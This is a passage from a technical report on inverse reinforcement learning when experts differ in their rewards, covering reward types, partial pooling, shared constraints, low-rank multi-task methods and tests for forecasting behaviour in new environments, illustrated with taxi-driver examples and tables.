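| True labels supplied, no sorting needed | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The random and clustered starts have almost the same held-out likelihood, but the reward error is 45% lower when starting from clusters and separate IRL fits. An analyst with real data sees only the likelihood and could easily keep the worse solution. Most of the remaining error persists when the labels are known (last row), so it doesn't come from sorting.

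Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. A preliminary clustering suggested about three types. Starting from clusters with separate IRL fits reduced the rounds needed from 3.3 to 1.2, but the held-out likelihood was about the same as from a random start. Starting from average features didn't reduce the rounds, which they attribute to clusters that overlap too much. They don't report a fit with one reward for all drivers, so the experiment can't show whether three rewards predict the trips better than one.

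When clusters overlap, EM should start with uncertain assignments. Kausik and colleagues recommend putting a probability of 0.8 on a record's assigned type, then dividing the remaining 0.2 equally among all types, including the assigned one. In their experiments, this helped EM reach the global maximum of the likelihood.

### Each type has its own shaping ambiguity

Even after sorting the demonstrations perfectly, the analyst still faces the single-expert problem for each type. The data determine each type's policy, but each type's reward still depends on its own unknown value function. If everyone acts in the same environment with the same discount factor, one shared reward leaves |S| numbers undetermined, and K types leave K × |S|. Identifying the types reduces the undetermined part to that of a model without types, as Kasahara and Shimotsu note in a footnote to the 2006 version of their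 paper, but no further.

A second environment therefore helps to identify a type's reward only if members of that type act in it. In the last section's example, the log-odds of choosing A were p + 0.5(q − p) in the first city and p + 0.2(q − p) in the second, where a dispatcher sometimes overruled the drivers. If all drivers of one type live in the first city and all drivers of the other live in the second, the analyst has only one equation in two unknowns for each type. Sorting the drivers by type then avoids inferring a false pooled reward, but the second city no longer helps to identify either type's reward.

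Partial overlap restores the gain, but the smaller group limits the precision. Suppose a type with p = 0 and q = 2 supplies 1,000 choices. The standard error of q − p is 0.45 if half the choices come from each city, but 0.99 if 950 come from the first city and 50 from the second. Dividing the experts into more types leaves fewer people in each, and a rare type may have nobody in one of the environments.

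Even when both types are present in both cities, the analyst may not know which group in one city matches which group in the other. Suppose p = 0 for every driver, and in each city q = 2 for half the drivers and −2 for the other half. The log-odds for these two groups are 1 and −1 in the first city, and 0.4 and −0.4 in the second. Pairing 1 with 0.4 gives the true reward, p = 0 and q = 2, but pairing 1 with −0.4 gives p = −1.33 and q = 3.33, the same false reward that came from pooling two drivers who disagreed.

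Both pairings fit all the data exactly, so EM may return either. With three types in each city, there are six possible pairings. If the types have different shares, such as 70% and 30%, and these shares are the same in both cities, they identify the correct pairing. Drivers recorded in both cities identify it without that assumption.

### Types that do not stand for rewards

EM groups people by behaviour, so anything that affects behaviour but is missing from the model can produce a type. Suppose every driver in both cities has q = 2, but the analyst doesn't know about the dispatcher and assumes that drivers always end up where they intended. The log-odds are 1 in the first city and 0.4 in the second, so the analyst finds one type with q = 2 and another with q = 0.8. Checking where each type's members were recorded would show that each type corresponds to a city, but a real difference between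 the cities' residents could produce the same pattern.

Location may also have influenced the types in Porto. The features included the distance driven in each region of the city, and one of the fitted differences was a preference for the eastern suburbs. Some of these drivers may have gone there only because their passengers were going there.

Experts who differ only in skill can also be split into separate types, because a higher temperature has the same effect on choices as smaller rewards. If half the drivers choose more randomly, with λ = 2 instead of 1, fitting a mixture with λ fixed at 1 for everyone produces a second type whose rewards are half as large. When one type's feature weights are all about the same multiple of another's, the analyst should refit the model with one shared set of weights and a separate temperature for each type. If the new model fits as well, the data provide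 no evidence that the two types want different things.

The types may also be arbitrary divisions of a continuum. Suppose drivers' staying rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so there are no distinct groups. If the analyst sees three choices per driver, a mixture of two equally common types that stay 21% and 79% of the time fits the data exactly, because the data depend only on the averages of the staying rate, its square and its cube, and the two types match all three. The theorem that three choices identify two types still holds, because it assumes that there are two types.

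A fourth choice per driver distinguishes the two models, because the continuum predicts that 20% of drivers stay exactly twice and the two types predict 17%. Three types would fit perfectly with four or five choices per driver. In general, K types can match any spread of staying rates if each driver makes at most 2K − 1 choices. If the best number of types keeps rising as the records get longer, the drivers probably differ by degree.

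## Fitting a shared part and an individual part together

When drivers differ by degree, sorting them into types ignores some of the differences. The analyst can instead give every driver a separate reward and link these rewards by writing the reward of driver i as

r_i = r₀ + d_i

where r₀ is the part that all drivers share and d_i is driver i's deviation from it. This additive model lets drivers want different things, while one driver's demonstrations still inform the estimate of another's reward.

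As in Beliaev and Pedarsani's model of skill, behaviour never determines the split between the two parts. Adding any function of states and actions to r₀ and subtracting it from every d_i leaves each driver's total reward unchanged, so their behaviour also stays the same in every environment and with every discount factor. With N drivers the model has N + 1 unknown functions, and even knowing every driver's reward exactly would give only the N sums r₀ + d_i. A second environment can reduce the shaping ambiguity but not this one. Amin and colleagues avoided the problem in their repeated tasks because the learner already knew one of the two parts, but an analyst who knows neither has to add an assumption.

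### Rules for dividing the reward

Suppose three drivers in the two-state town care only about where they are, so p = 0 for all of them, and their values of q are 1, 2 and 6. The table shows how four rules divide these rewards. The last column gives the forecast for a new driver with γ = 0.5 when the analyst knows only the shared part of that driver's reward.

| Rule | Shared q | Deviations | New driver stays in A |
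|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations average to zero | 3 | −2, −1, 3 | 81.8% |
| Smallest sum of squared deviations | 3 | −2, −1, 3 | 81.8% |
| Smallest sum of absolute deviations | 2 | −1, 0, 4 | 73.1% |
| First driver is the reference | 1 | 0, 1, 5 | 62.2% |

All four rules give the same forecasts for the three drivers in the sample. The choice of rule matters for people outside the sample, and for a machine meant to pursue the common goal without anyone's personal tastes.

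If the deviations must average to zero, the shared part is the average reward, which one extreme driver can shift a long way. Minimising the sum of absolute deviations instead makes the shared part the median and sets some deviations to exactly zero. This sparsity suits a group in which most people share a reward and a few depart from it, or in which people differ on only a few features. However, the method doesn't always give a unique shared part. If two drivers have q values of −2 and 2, every shared value from −2 to 2 gives the same total absolute deviation.

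Penalising the size of the deviations can hide real disagreement when the analyst doesn't know each driver's reward exactly. The patient and impatient drivers in the earlier example preferred opposite places, but the pooled reward, p = −1.33 and q = 3.33, reproduced both drivers' behaviour exactly although neither of them held it. In the additive model, this reward fits perfectly with both deviations at zero, where any penalty on their size is already at its minimum. The analyst therefore still gets the false pooled reward, and the drivers appear to agree even though the model allows them to differ. Requiring the deviations to average to zero avoids this error only because it leaves each driver's shaping ambiguity unchanged.

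### How much to borrow from the group

With limited data, a rule that favors small deviations also changes the estimates of individual rewards. A squared penalty on the deviations is equivalent to assuming that they come from a normal distribution around zero, and a heavier penalty corresponds to a narrower distribution. This produces partial pooling, in which the estimate of each expert's reward combines that expert's data with the group's.

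Take a single number, such as how much a driver dislikes tolls. Suppose its true value varies between drivers with a variance of 0.25, and that each demonstration measures a driver's value with a noise variance of 4. The average of n demonstrations then has a noise variance of 4/n. There are many drivers, so the analyst knows the group average almost exactly. The partially pooled estimate is

w × (driver's own average) + (1 − w) × (group average)

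and its expected squared error is 4w²/n + 0.25(1 − w)². The first term comes from noise in the driver's own data, and the second from treating the driver as more typical than they are. The sum is smallest when

w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 4/n)

| Demonstrations per driver | Weight on own data | Error, own data only | Error, group average only | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
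| 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

If the group average is 2 and a driver's own data suggest 3, the estimate is 2.2 after four demonstrations and 2.8 after 64. With four demonstrations, ignoring the differences between drivers is almost as accurate as modeling them, but with 64 it produces five times the error. Partial pooling has its largest advantage at 16 demonstrations over using either the group average or the driver's own data alone, because the two are then equally informative.

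These errors are averages over drivers, and partial pooling can be less accurate for an unusual driver. With four demonstrations, it has a larger expected error than using only the driver's own data for anyone more than about 1.22 from the group average. If the differences are normally distributed, that is about 1.4% of drivers. An analyst who cares most about unusual drivers, for example because they are the ones a new toll would hurt, should check their estimates separately.

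The shape of the distribution matters too. Two equal camps, one 0.5 above the average and the other 0.5 below, also have a variance of 0.25. With four demonstrations per driver, a model that includes the two camps has an expected error of 0.199, barely below the 0.2 from partial pooling. With 64, its error is 0.017, compared with 0.05 from partial pooling, because there is enough data to identify most drivers' camps. An analyst with few demonstrations per driver therefore loses little by assuming that drivers vary continuously, even if they fall into distinct camps.

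The calculation treated the variance between drivers as known. In practice, the analyst can estimate it by comparing how much the drivers' averages vary with how much they would vary from noise alone. With four demonstrations per driver, the averages have an expected variance of 1.25, of which 1 comes from noise and 0.25 from differences between drivers. With ten drivers, the standard error of the observed variance is about 0.59, more than twice the 0.25 that the analyst is trying to estimate. With a thousand drivers, it is about 0.06.

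A full model of this kind has to estimate rewards, skill and the group's distribution together. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that every expert's reward comes from one common distribution, which is unknown and has its own prior. Each expert also has their own precision, the inverse of the temperature. Rewards cannot be negative and must sum to one over the states, which separates the size of the reward from the precision.

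The simplest of their algorithms draws a candidate distribution, then draws a reward and a precision for each expert from it. It repeats this many times and weights each draw by the probability of all the demonstrations under that draw. Almost every draw fits at least one expert badly and gets practically no weight, so the algorithm is very inefficient when demonstrations are long. For larger problems, they used a sampler that moves gradually between candidates.

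In one experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf simulated 20 experts with different rewards and recorded one demonstration of 50 steps from each. The policies from the hierarchical model lost less reward than those from a model with one common reward. The advantage grew with the number of experts, while the common-reward model slowly got worse. The simulation drew its rewards from the same kind of hierarchy the hierarchical model assumes, so it doesn't show how well the method works when experts' rewards are distributed differently.

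They also proposed a version without a temperature, which puts a probability distribution on how far each expert falls short of optimal. Kim and colleagues later had the analyst state a fixed limit instead. An analyst who is unsure how skilled the experts are may find a distribution easier to justify than a single number.

### When a driver's own data contain no estimate

A driver's choices reveal some components of the reward better than others. Partial pooling gives less weight to the driver's own data for components where those data are noisier. If a component can be identified only by comparing experts, the driver's own data give no estimate of it, so the driver's value for that component comes from the prior.

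In the earlier example of two cities, one with a dispatcher, the log-odds of choosing A were p + 0.5b in the first city and p + 0.2b in the second, where b = q − p is the bonus for being in A. Suppose a lottery assigns each of many drivers to one city, and the average log-odds are 1 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The two equations then give group averages of p = 0 and b = 2. One driver in the first city has a very long record that shows log-odds of 1.5, so p + 0.5b = 1.5 for this driver, but we can't tell from the record whether the extra 0.5 comes from p or b. The table shows the estimates under three priors, all with the same group averages.

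| How the prior says drivers vary | Estimated p | Estimated b | Forecast: chooses A in second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in p | 0.5 | 2 | 71.1% |
| Equally in p and b, independently | 0.4 | 2.2 | 69.8% |
| Only in b | 0 | 3 | 64.6% |

Another year of recordings from the first city would not change these numbers. A statistical package would still report an estimate and an interval for this driver's b, but both would depend on the prior.

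To estimate the prior from the other drivers, the analyst can use the variation in log-odds within each city, which gives one equation per city after a correction for sampling noise. The three unknowns are the variance of p, the variance of b and their covariance, so with two cities the analyst has to make an assumption about one of them, for instance that p and b vary independently. A third city in which choices have a different effect on location would supply the missing equation. That would still describe only the group, and learning this driver's own b would require observing the same driver in another city.

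The hierarchical model also needs the lottery, because it assumes that the drivers in both cities come from the same population. This is a weaker assumption than that everyone shares a reward. If the drivers come from different populations, the average reward is wrong, and the individual deviations don't correct it because they are measured from that average.

### One task and several strategies

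Tennis players all want to win the point, but some rush to the net and others wait at the baseline. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* to motivate modelling each demonstrator's reward as the sum of a task reward that everyone shares and a separate reward for the demonstrator's strategy. They assume demonstrators care more about the task than the strategy, so they penalise the size of the strategy rewards.

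"Distillation" usually means training one neural network to reproduce another's output. Here, that could mean fitting a complete reward for every strategy and then training a task network to match what those rewards have in common. Chen and colleagues argue that this is inefficient, because the penalty for mismatch pulls every strategy's reward towards a task network that hasn't learned anything yet. In their method, each strategy's reward is the sum of the task network's output and a strategy network's output from the start, so every demonstration trains the task network directly. The training follows adversarial IRL, which trains the reward to score demonstrations above the policy's attempts and trains the policy to earn a high reward.

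They call the penalty an L2 penalty, which normally means squares, but the printed formula takes the norm of a single number at each state and action, which is its absolute value. For the three drivers in the town, the shared q would be 3 or 2, depending on which penalty is used.

They tested the method on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with 20 strategies, and on a one-legged robot that could hop or crawl. The learned task reward had a correlation with the true one of 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for the robot, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for a single reward fitted to all the demonstrations. For the pole, the strategy rewards had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true strategic preferences, but only 0.64 when they fitted each strategy alone.

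The simulation made these results easier to get because it generated the strategies in the form the model assumes, by adding a bonus for distinctive behaviour to the task reward. Some strategies leaned the pole left and others right, so the preferences could partly cancel. If all 20 had leaned left, the solution with the lowest penalty would have treated leaning left as part of the task.

In the table-tennis study, ten students guided a robot arm by hand to return balls with a push, a slice and a topspin stroke, each on the forehand and the backhand. Each student recorded every combination three times, for a total of 180 recordings. After training, the robot hit 83% of the balls it received, and it returned 90% with topspin, its best stroke.

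Chen and colleagues had no true reward to compare with, so they altered recordings of successful returns to make the ball miss. The average task reward fell from 1.476 to 1.284, which shows that the task reward responds to the path of the ball. The drop is weaker evidence that the reward captures the students' goal, because every recording in the data was a success and any path unlike those in the data might have scored lower.

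The students also didn't choose their strokes. Each watched a video of the stroke to perform, and the researchers kept only recordings that resembled it and gave the method the stroke labels. The individual parts therefore describe strokes, and the model doesn't represent the ten students' own preferences. An analyst with ordinary traffic records would first have to work out the drivers' strategies, and nobody would have told the drivers to pursue the same goal.

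### Shared prohibitions

The split is easier to justify when the shared and individual parts have different forms. Cautious and impatient drivers weigh time against comfort differently, but neither can drive through a wall. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) models the shared part as a set of forbidden states and the individual part as weights on features. Paths through a forbidden state have probability zero for every expert. The probabilities of other paths follow maximum entropy IRL, with separate weights for each type of expert.

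The method repeatedly sorts the demonstrations into types, refits the weights and looks for new constraints. Only states that no expert visited are candidate constraints, because forbidding a visited state would make at least one demonstration impossible. The method adds the candidate that raises the likelihood most, and stops when the improvement per demonstration falls below a threshold.

Forbidding an unvisited state never lowers the likelihood. Suppose there is one type of expert and the current model gives paths through the state a total probability of m. Ruling those paths out divides the probability of every other path by 1 − m, so the average log-likelihood rises by −log(1 − m). With a threshold of 0.05, the method forbids any unvisited state for which m is above 4.9%. With a threshold of 2, the highest that Shah and colleagues tried, m must exceed 86%, and the method could miss many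 real walls.

If each demonstration has a 5% probability of passing through a permitted state, 20 demonstrations will all miss it 36% of the time, and 100 will all miss it 0.6% of the time. The researchers used 20 demonstrations on a small grid, ten from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The method correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had happened to cross.

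Over 50 repetitions with a threshold of 0.05, an average of 13% of the inferred constraints were false. Fitting a single type of expert instead of two raised this only to 14%. Individual preferences made little difference to the constraints, probably because the list of candidate constraints depends only on where no expert went.

An analyst who used this method on cab data could wrongly conclude that a street is closed when no recorded driver happened to need it. The analyst would then forecast that nobody will use the street even when a nearby bridge shuts. The method can also miss a real constraint. If one driver in the sample takes an illegal turn, the method can never infer that the turn is forbidden, even if every other driver avoids it.

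### A few basis functions for everyone

In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) show that the analyst can fill gaps in one expert's coverage with demonstrations from experts who have different rewards, if the experts' policies are combinations of a few common patterns.

They measure each action's log-odds against a fixed reference action. For expert i, the log-odds of action a in state s are

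Θ_i(s,a) = W_i1 φ₁(s,a) + … + W_ik φ_k(s,a)

All experts share the same k basis functions φ, and each expert has their own k weights. A table of the weighted sums, with one row per expert and one column per state-action pair, therefore has rank at most k. An additive model of the log-odds is a special case in which one basis function has the same weight for every expert.

For example, let k be 1, and consider two drivers' log-odds of choosing a tunnel and of choosing a toll road. The first driver's log-odds are 1 for the tunnel and 0.5 for the toll road. The second driver's log-odds are 2 for the tunnel and unknown for the toll road, because this driver has never been near it. With rank one, the second driver's row must be a multiple of the first's, so the missing entry is 1. If the first driver's log-odds had both been zero, any value for the missing entry would have been consistent with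 rank one.

The basis functions have no separate meaning, because replacing φ₁ and φ₂ with their sum and difference, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves every policy unchanged. The analyst therefore shouldn't interpret one basis function as "dislike of tolls".

### Which experts visited each state

The two-driver example shows why the number of visits isn't enough. If k is 4, at least four experts with sufficiently different weights must visit each state. A hundred drivers with identical tastes who use the same street count as only one of those four. Each expert must also visit states where the basis functions differ enough to reveal its four weights.

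These are minimum requirements. The full coverage condition considers errors Δ in the table of log-odds, restricted to a set that contains every error the estimator is likely to make. Let d(i,s) be the share of the data that comes from expert i in state s. The coverage coefficient c₀ is the smallest value of

Σ d(i,s) |Δ_i(s)|² / Σ |Δ_i(s)|²

over all nonzero errors in the set, where |Δ_i(s)|² adds up the squared errors over actions and both sums are over experts and states. The coefficient is zero if some error affects only pairs of experts and states that the data never cover. It can be positive even when some pairs are missing, as long as every possible error also changes something that the data do show.

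Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting simulated data. In some states, they removed observations of the experts who contributed most to one direction. In others, they removed the same number of observations regardless of direction. As they deleted more, errors in the targeted direction grew, and by more than in the comparison states. An analyst planning a study should therefore seek out drivers with unusual tastes for rarely used streets, instead of just recording more trips there.

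If c₀ is positive, the total error in the log-odds (the square root of the summed squares) is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most about

C √(kν log(2(N + |S||A|)/δ) / n) / c₀

Here n is the total number of recorded choices, ν is larger when the data concentrate on one expert or state, and C depends on the number of actions and the largest possible log-odds. The same theorem bounds how much reward each expert would lose in a new environment by following the policy computed from their recovered reward. That bound also grows with how much converting policies to rewards magnifies errors in the states the new policy visits.

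The formula shows what makes the problem harder, but its constants are too large for planning. One of the paper's examples has two experts, two states and two actions, with one expert missing from one state. If log-odds never exceed 1 in absolute value and δ is 0.05, the full bound requires several trillion recorded choices to guarantee a total error below 1.

### Three simulated domains

After fitting the log-odds, the method converts each basis function into a reward and combines these k rewards using each expert's weights. This shortcut saves computation, because even a thousand experts require only k conversions. It is inexact because the conversion formula needs log-probabilities, and turning log-odds into probabilities involves a normalising term that differs for each expert and isn't a weighted sum of the basis functions. The guarantee covers the exact calculation, but the main experiments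 use the shortcut. In 12 direct comparisons, each version recovered the reward better five times, and two were too close to call.

Tran and colleagues used three simulations. In one, agents collect coloured objects in four connected rooms and see only their surroundings. In another, drivers on a multi-lane road differ in how they weigh speed, collisions, distance to the car ahead and lane changes. The third is a recommender system whose users tire of a topic after five to eight clicks. The rewards in each simulation used four features, which the methods weren't given.

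The table gives the correlation between recovered and true rewards in states that an expert never visited but others did. Each of the 128 experts made 500 decisions. The "reward types" method sorts the experts into four groups and lets an expert's reward be a blend of the groups' rewards.

| Domain | Low-rank method | Four reward types | Separate fit for each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
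| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The low-rank method's advantage over separate fits is largest for the recommender, where users who tire of a topic leave large parts of the state space unvisited. On the highway, with only 100 decisions per driver, separate fits had a correlation of −0.10, while the low-rank method reached 0.84. With 10,000 decisions each from a smaller group of drivers, separate fits came close to the low-rank method because each driver had visited most of the states that mattered.

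Naive pooling did much worse. When the researchers fitted one reward to all the experts in those smaller groups of five or eight, the correlations in unvisited states were 0.09, 0.15 and 0.00, in the order of the table, even with 10,000 decisions per expert. A single reward is fitted to data from every state that any expert visited, but it can't represent the differences between experts.

To test transfer, the researchers made the recommender show users less of their favourite topics, which pushed them into states they had rarely visited. Returns under the low-rank method didn't fall detectably as users spent more time in unfamiliar states. Returns under two methods that fit each user separately fell by about 17 percentage points for every extra tenth of the time spent there. The researchers ran this test only on the recommender because they could calculate its best possible policy exactly.

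The simulated experts suited the method because four features determined their rewards and the researchers set k to 4. This doesn't guarantee a rank of exactly four, because planning ahead can make the policies more complicated than the rewards. Results gradually worsened when k was set too low, but setting it too high did little harm. Tran and colleagues have not yet tried the method on recorded human behaviour. Real drivers may have opinions about a particular street that don't follow from their other tastes. The method could infer those opinions wrongly, and if the drivers never use that street, the data can't reveal the mistake.

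### Better coverage with the same ambiguity

All the experts in these simulations acted in the same environment, so comparing them couldn't reduce the shaping ambiguity. The method recovers a unique reward because it assumes that, for every expert and state, a known weighted average of the rewards for the different actions equals a known number. This normalisation gives |S| equations per expert, exactly enough to determine the |S| values that behaviour leaves open. In the experiments, the unweighted average over actions was zero in every state.

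In the two-state town, the normalisation requires the average rewards in A and B to be equal. Their difference is q − p, the bonus for being in A, so q must equal p. The driver with γ = 0.5, p = 0 and q = 2 stays in A 73.1% of the time, and the normalised reward that fits this behaviour is p = q = 1. Under this reward, a driver with γ = 0.9 would also stay 73.1% of the time, but the correct figure is 85.8%.

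The researchers normalised the true rewards in the same way before calculating the correlations, so the correlations don't show whether the restriction would suit real people. The restriction would be wrong for anyone who likes being in some places more than others. Pooling gives the method more coverage. An analyst with demonstrations from the same drivers in two sufficiently different cities could use low-rank policies to fill in the streets each driver missed, then compare each driver's two policies to identify the reward without assuming a normalisation.

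## Choosing a model and checking it on new people and new environments

An analyst can choose among a pooled reward, reward types, partly shared rewards and a separate reward for each driver. The right choice depends on how the analyst plans to use the result.

| Use | What the data must determine | Models that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the same people in a new environment | Each person's reward, apart from differences that don't affect behaviour there | Individual rewards or types, if each person or type acted in enough environments; partly shared rewards if records are short |
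| Forecast a new person | How rewards vary in the population that the person comes from | Types or partly shared rewards |
| Choose one policy for everyone | Each group's reward, on a common scale | Types, partly shared or individual rewards, plus a rule for combining them |

If everyone really has the same reward, a pooled reward serves all three uses and needs the fewest demonstrations per person.

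### When the missing part of the reward doesn't matter

An analyst can forecast behavior in one particular environment without identifying the reward up to a constant. Suppose a river with no bridge divides a town, and each bank is a copy of the two-state town. Two drivers with the same reward and discount factors of 0.2 and 0.5 work some shifts on each bank. Their choices can't show whether they prefer one bank to the other, because nobody can cross. For the same reason, this preference has no effect on what a third driver with γ = 0.9 will do until the city builds a bridge.

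Rolland and colleagues turn this idea into a test. Let M₁₂ be the matrix from their identification theorem for the two observed experts, and M₁₂₃ the larger matrix that includes a third expert in the new environment. Every reward that fits the two experts gives the right behaviour in the new environment if and only if

rank(M₁₂₃) − |S| = rank(M₁₂)

The third expert adds |S| unknown values. If the rank also rises by |S|, that expert's behaviour does not narrow down the reward any further.

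Any reward that fits both experts differs from the true reward by a term that is a shaping term in both observed environments. The condition is sufficient because it makes every such term a shaping term in the new environment too, so the term doesn't change behaviour there. If the condition fails, at least one reward that fits both experts leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

The divided town has four places, so identification up to a constant requires a rank of 7, but the two drivers' matrix has rank 6. Adding the driver with γ = 0.9 raises the rank to 10. The condition holds because 10 − 4 = 6, which is the two drivers' rank. If a new bridge means that moving from one of the places takes drivers to the other bank, the rank becomes 11, and the condition fails because 11 − 4 = 7.

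Rolland and colleagues also show that two discount factors in one environment are enough to forecast behaviour under any third if one action commutes with all the others. An action commutes with another if taking them in either order leads to the same states with the same probabilities. Waiting is such an action if nothing changes in the meantime. Without a commuting action the forecast can fail, as in their example with three states and two actions, where the two sides of the condition are 5 and 4.

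### The windy grid and the investing firm

Their windy grid has 400 states (100 squares times four wind directions). The wind prevents full identification, however many experts there are. But the condition for transfer to other wind patterns held once there were four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind. The researchers trained a policy on the recovered reward for a wind pattern that none of the four had faced, and it matched the policy trained on the true reward.

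The researchers conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions. This is plausible because any distribution over four directions is a weighted sum of four sufficiently different distributions (some weights may be negative), so a fifth would add nothing new.

In the investment model, the two observed firms faced productivity shocks with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04. Observing both firms was not enough to identify the reward, but the condition still held for a third firm with a volatility of 0.6, and the recovered reward gave the correct investment policy for that firm.

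All three firms accumulated capital by the same rule. If the third firm's capital had depreciated faster, a false reward that fits the first two firms could have given the wrong forecast. The analyst therefore has to repeat the test for each new environment.

These experiments used exact policies. With finitely many demonstrations, the condition, like the identification theorem, doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. For a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in a new environment by the larger of two terms. The first term shrinks as the recovered reward fits the expert better. The second is proportional to sin²θ, where θ is the largest principal angle between the shaping subspaces of the old and new environments, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

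In the two-state town, this second term is about a thousand times larger for a forecast from γ = 0.2 to γ = 0.5 than for one from γ = 0.49 to γ = 0.50. A wide angle between two drivers makes them informative together, but it also makes forecasting one from the other risky.

### What the condition guarantees when experts differ

The proof assumes that one true reward explains both experts. If their rewards differ, the condition guarantees only that all the rewards that fit both experts give the same forecast, which can be wrong for everyone. The pooled reward of the patient and impatient drivers was unique, so the condition held for every new environment. But for a driver with γ = 0.9, the pooled reward predicted staying in A more often than either driver's own reward did.

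The analyst can still apply the condition to one person or one reward type at a time, counting only the environments in which that person or members of that type acted. If all members of a type live in one city, that type has only one environment, even if the whole data set covers many cities.

### A driver nobody has recorded

To forecast a new person's behavior, the analyst needs the distribution of rewards, because the average reward can give the wrong answer. In the last section, three drivers with γ = 0.5 had q values of 1, 2 and 6. A forecast based on the average q, 3, is that a new driver will stay in A 81.8% of the time. If the new driver is equally likely to resemble any of the three, the correct forecast is the average of their staying rates, 62.2%, 73.1% and 95.3%, which is 76.9%. The first forecast is too high because the third driver's strong preference raises the average q a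 lot, while that driver's staying rate cannot exceed 100%.

Once the new driver has made a few choices, a model with types or partial pooling can combine them with the group's data. Before the first choice, separate fits are useful only as a sample for estimating the distribution.

### Leaving out a person or an environment

The analyst can test a model by fitting it to part of the data and predicting the rest. Leaving out one person tests whether the others' demonstrations predict what that person does in an environment where the others also acted. Leaving out one environment tests whether behaviour in the other environments predicts behaviour there.

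The two-city example shows why the analyst needs both checks. All drivers have γ = 0.5 and no preference about the choice itself (p = 0). In the first city they always end up where they intended, and in the second a dispatcher overrules them 30% of the time. In a third city, added here, the dispatcher sends drivers to A or B at random whatever they choose, and drivers choose A half the time. The table shows forecasts from a pooled reward with plenty of data.

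| Who drives | Left-out driver in the first city: forecast | Actual | Left-out third city: forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has q = 2 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| q = 2 in the first city, q = 1 in the second | 73.1% | 73.1% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| An equal mix of q = 1 and q = 2 in every city | 67.7% | 62.2% or 73.1% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

In the second row, leaving out the third city shows that the pooled reward is wrong, but leaving out a driver does not, because neighbours predict each other perfectly. In the third row, the pooled reward forecasts the third city well, but its predictions for each driver are off by about 5 percentage points.

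When the forecast for a left-out person fails, that person behaves differently from the others. The cause could be a difference in skill, planning horizon or beliefs, but it can't be shaping ambiguity, because everyone acts in the same environment. The analyst should then try a model with types or partly shared rewards, and use the tests from earlier sections to find out what kind of difference it is.

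A failed forecast for a left-out environment has more possible causes. The remaining environments may not determine the reward well enough to predict behavior in the one left out. The analyst can check this by applying Rolland and colleagues' condition with the left-out environment as the new one. This check is of little use with only two environments, because leaving one out leaves the full shaping ambiguity in the other. If the condition holds, the people in the environments may have different rewards, or the analyst may have the dynamics wrong. Observing the same people in every environment rules out a difference in rewards between people, provided their rewards are stable.

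Both checks need enough data. With 100 recorded choices per city, the 8.3-point gap in the second row is only about 0.8 standard errors, and with 1,000 it is about 2.5. In the third row, a single driver has to make about 300 choices in the first city before the gap reaches two standard errors.

The analyst should also compare the forecast for a left-out environment with the much simpler forecast that people will choose as they did before. In experiments by Villin and colleagues, when all ten environments differed to a similar degree, a policy copied from one of them had a worst shortfall of 0.15 in unseen environments. This was better than a reward learned in one environment but far worse than a reward learned from all ten. When some environments were nearly alike and others isolated, a reward learned from demonstrations spread evenly over all ten did no better than copying (both 0.20).

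### More trips by the same driver in the same city

A common way to check a model is to hold back some of each person's choices and see how well the model predicts them. This can't reveal a wrong reward if the held-out choices come from the same person, environment and discount factor as the rest. By the single-expert formula, every value function v gives a reward that produces the same policy, so all these rewards give the same probability to any held-out choice.

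The three rewards for one cab driver in the first section are an example. Each has an expected log-likelihood of about −597 on 1,000 new choices, half of them in each place, but they give different forecasts for the driver's last choice before going off shift. More held-out choices would not help the analyst choose between them.

Such a check is still worth doing because it can reveal overfitting or features that describe the driver poorly. Islam and colleagues went further by testing on new people, a later class of students, but with the same tutor. None of the three human studies compared earlier in this report tested its forecasts on people in a new environment.

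### Acting on a set of rewards

Sometimes the condition for transfer fails, the remaining rewards recommend different actions, and the analyst can't collect more data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to choose a policy in this case. The analyst can pick any reward that fits, which works only if the guess is lucky. More cautiously, the analyst can minimise the loss under the least favourable reward, but this can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

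A policy's loss under a given reward is the best attainable total reward minus the policy's own total. The best attainable total doesn't depend on which policy the analyst picks, and the policy's own total is linear in the reward. Therefore, the policy with the smallest average loss over a set of rewards is the one that is best for their average, called the centroid of the set.

The centroid depends on how much weight each reward gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favors some policies over others, because more of these rewards lead to them. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the value function and of the differences in value between actions. For a soft-optimal expert, this gives equal weight to all policies whose action probabilities exceed a stated minimum.

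With these weights, positive and negative shaping terms cancel in the average. After rescaling, the centroid for a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state is

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

In the cab driver's table, this is the reward with v = (0, 0). For an expert who always takes the best action, the centroid gives 1 to that action and 0 to the others in each state the expert visits. An analyst can estimate either version from the demonstrations without knowing the dynamics.

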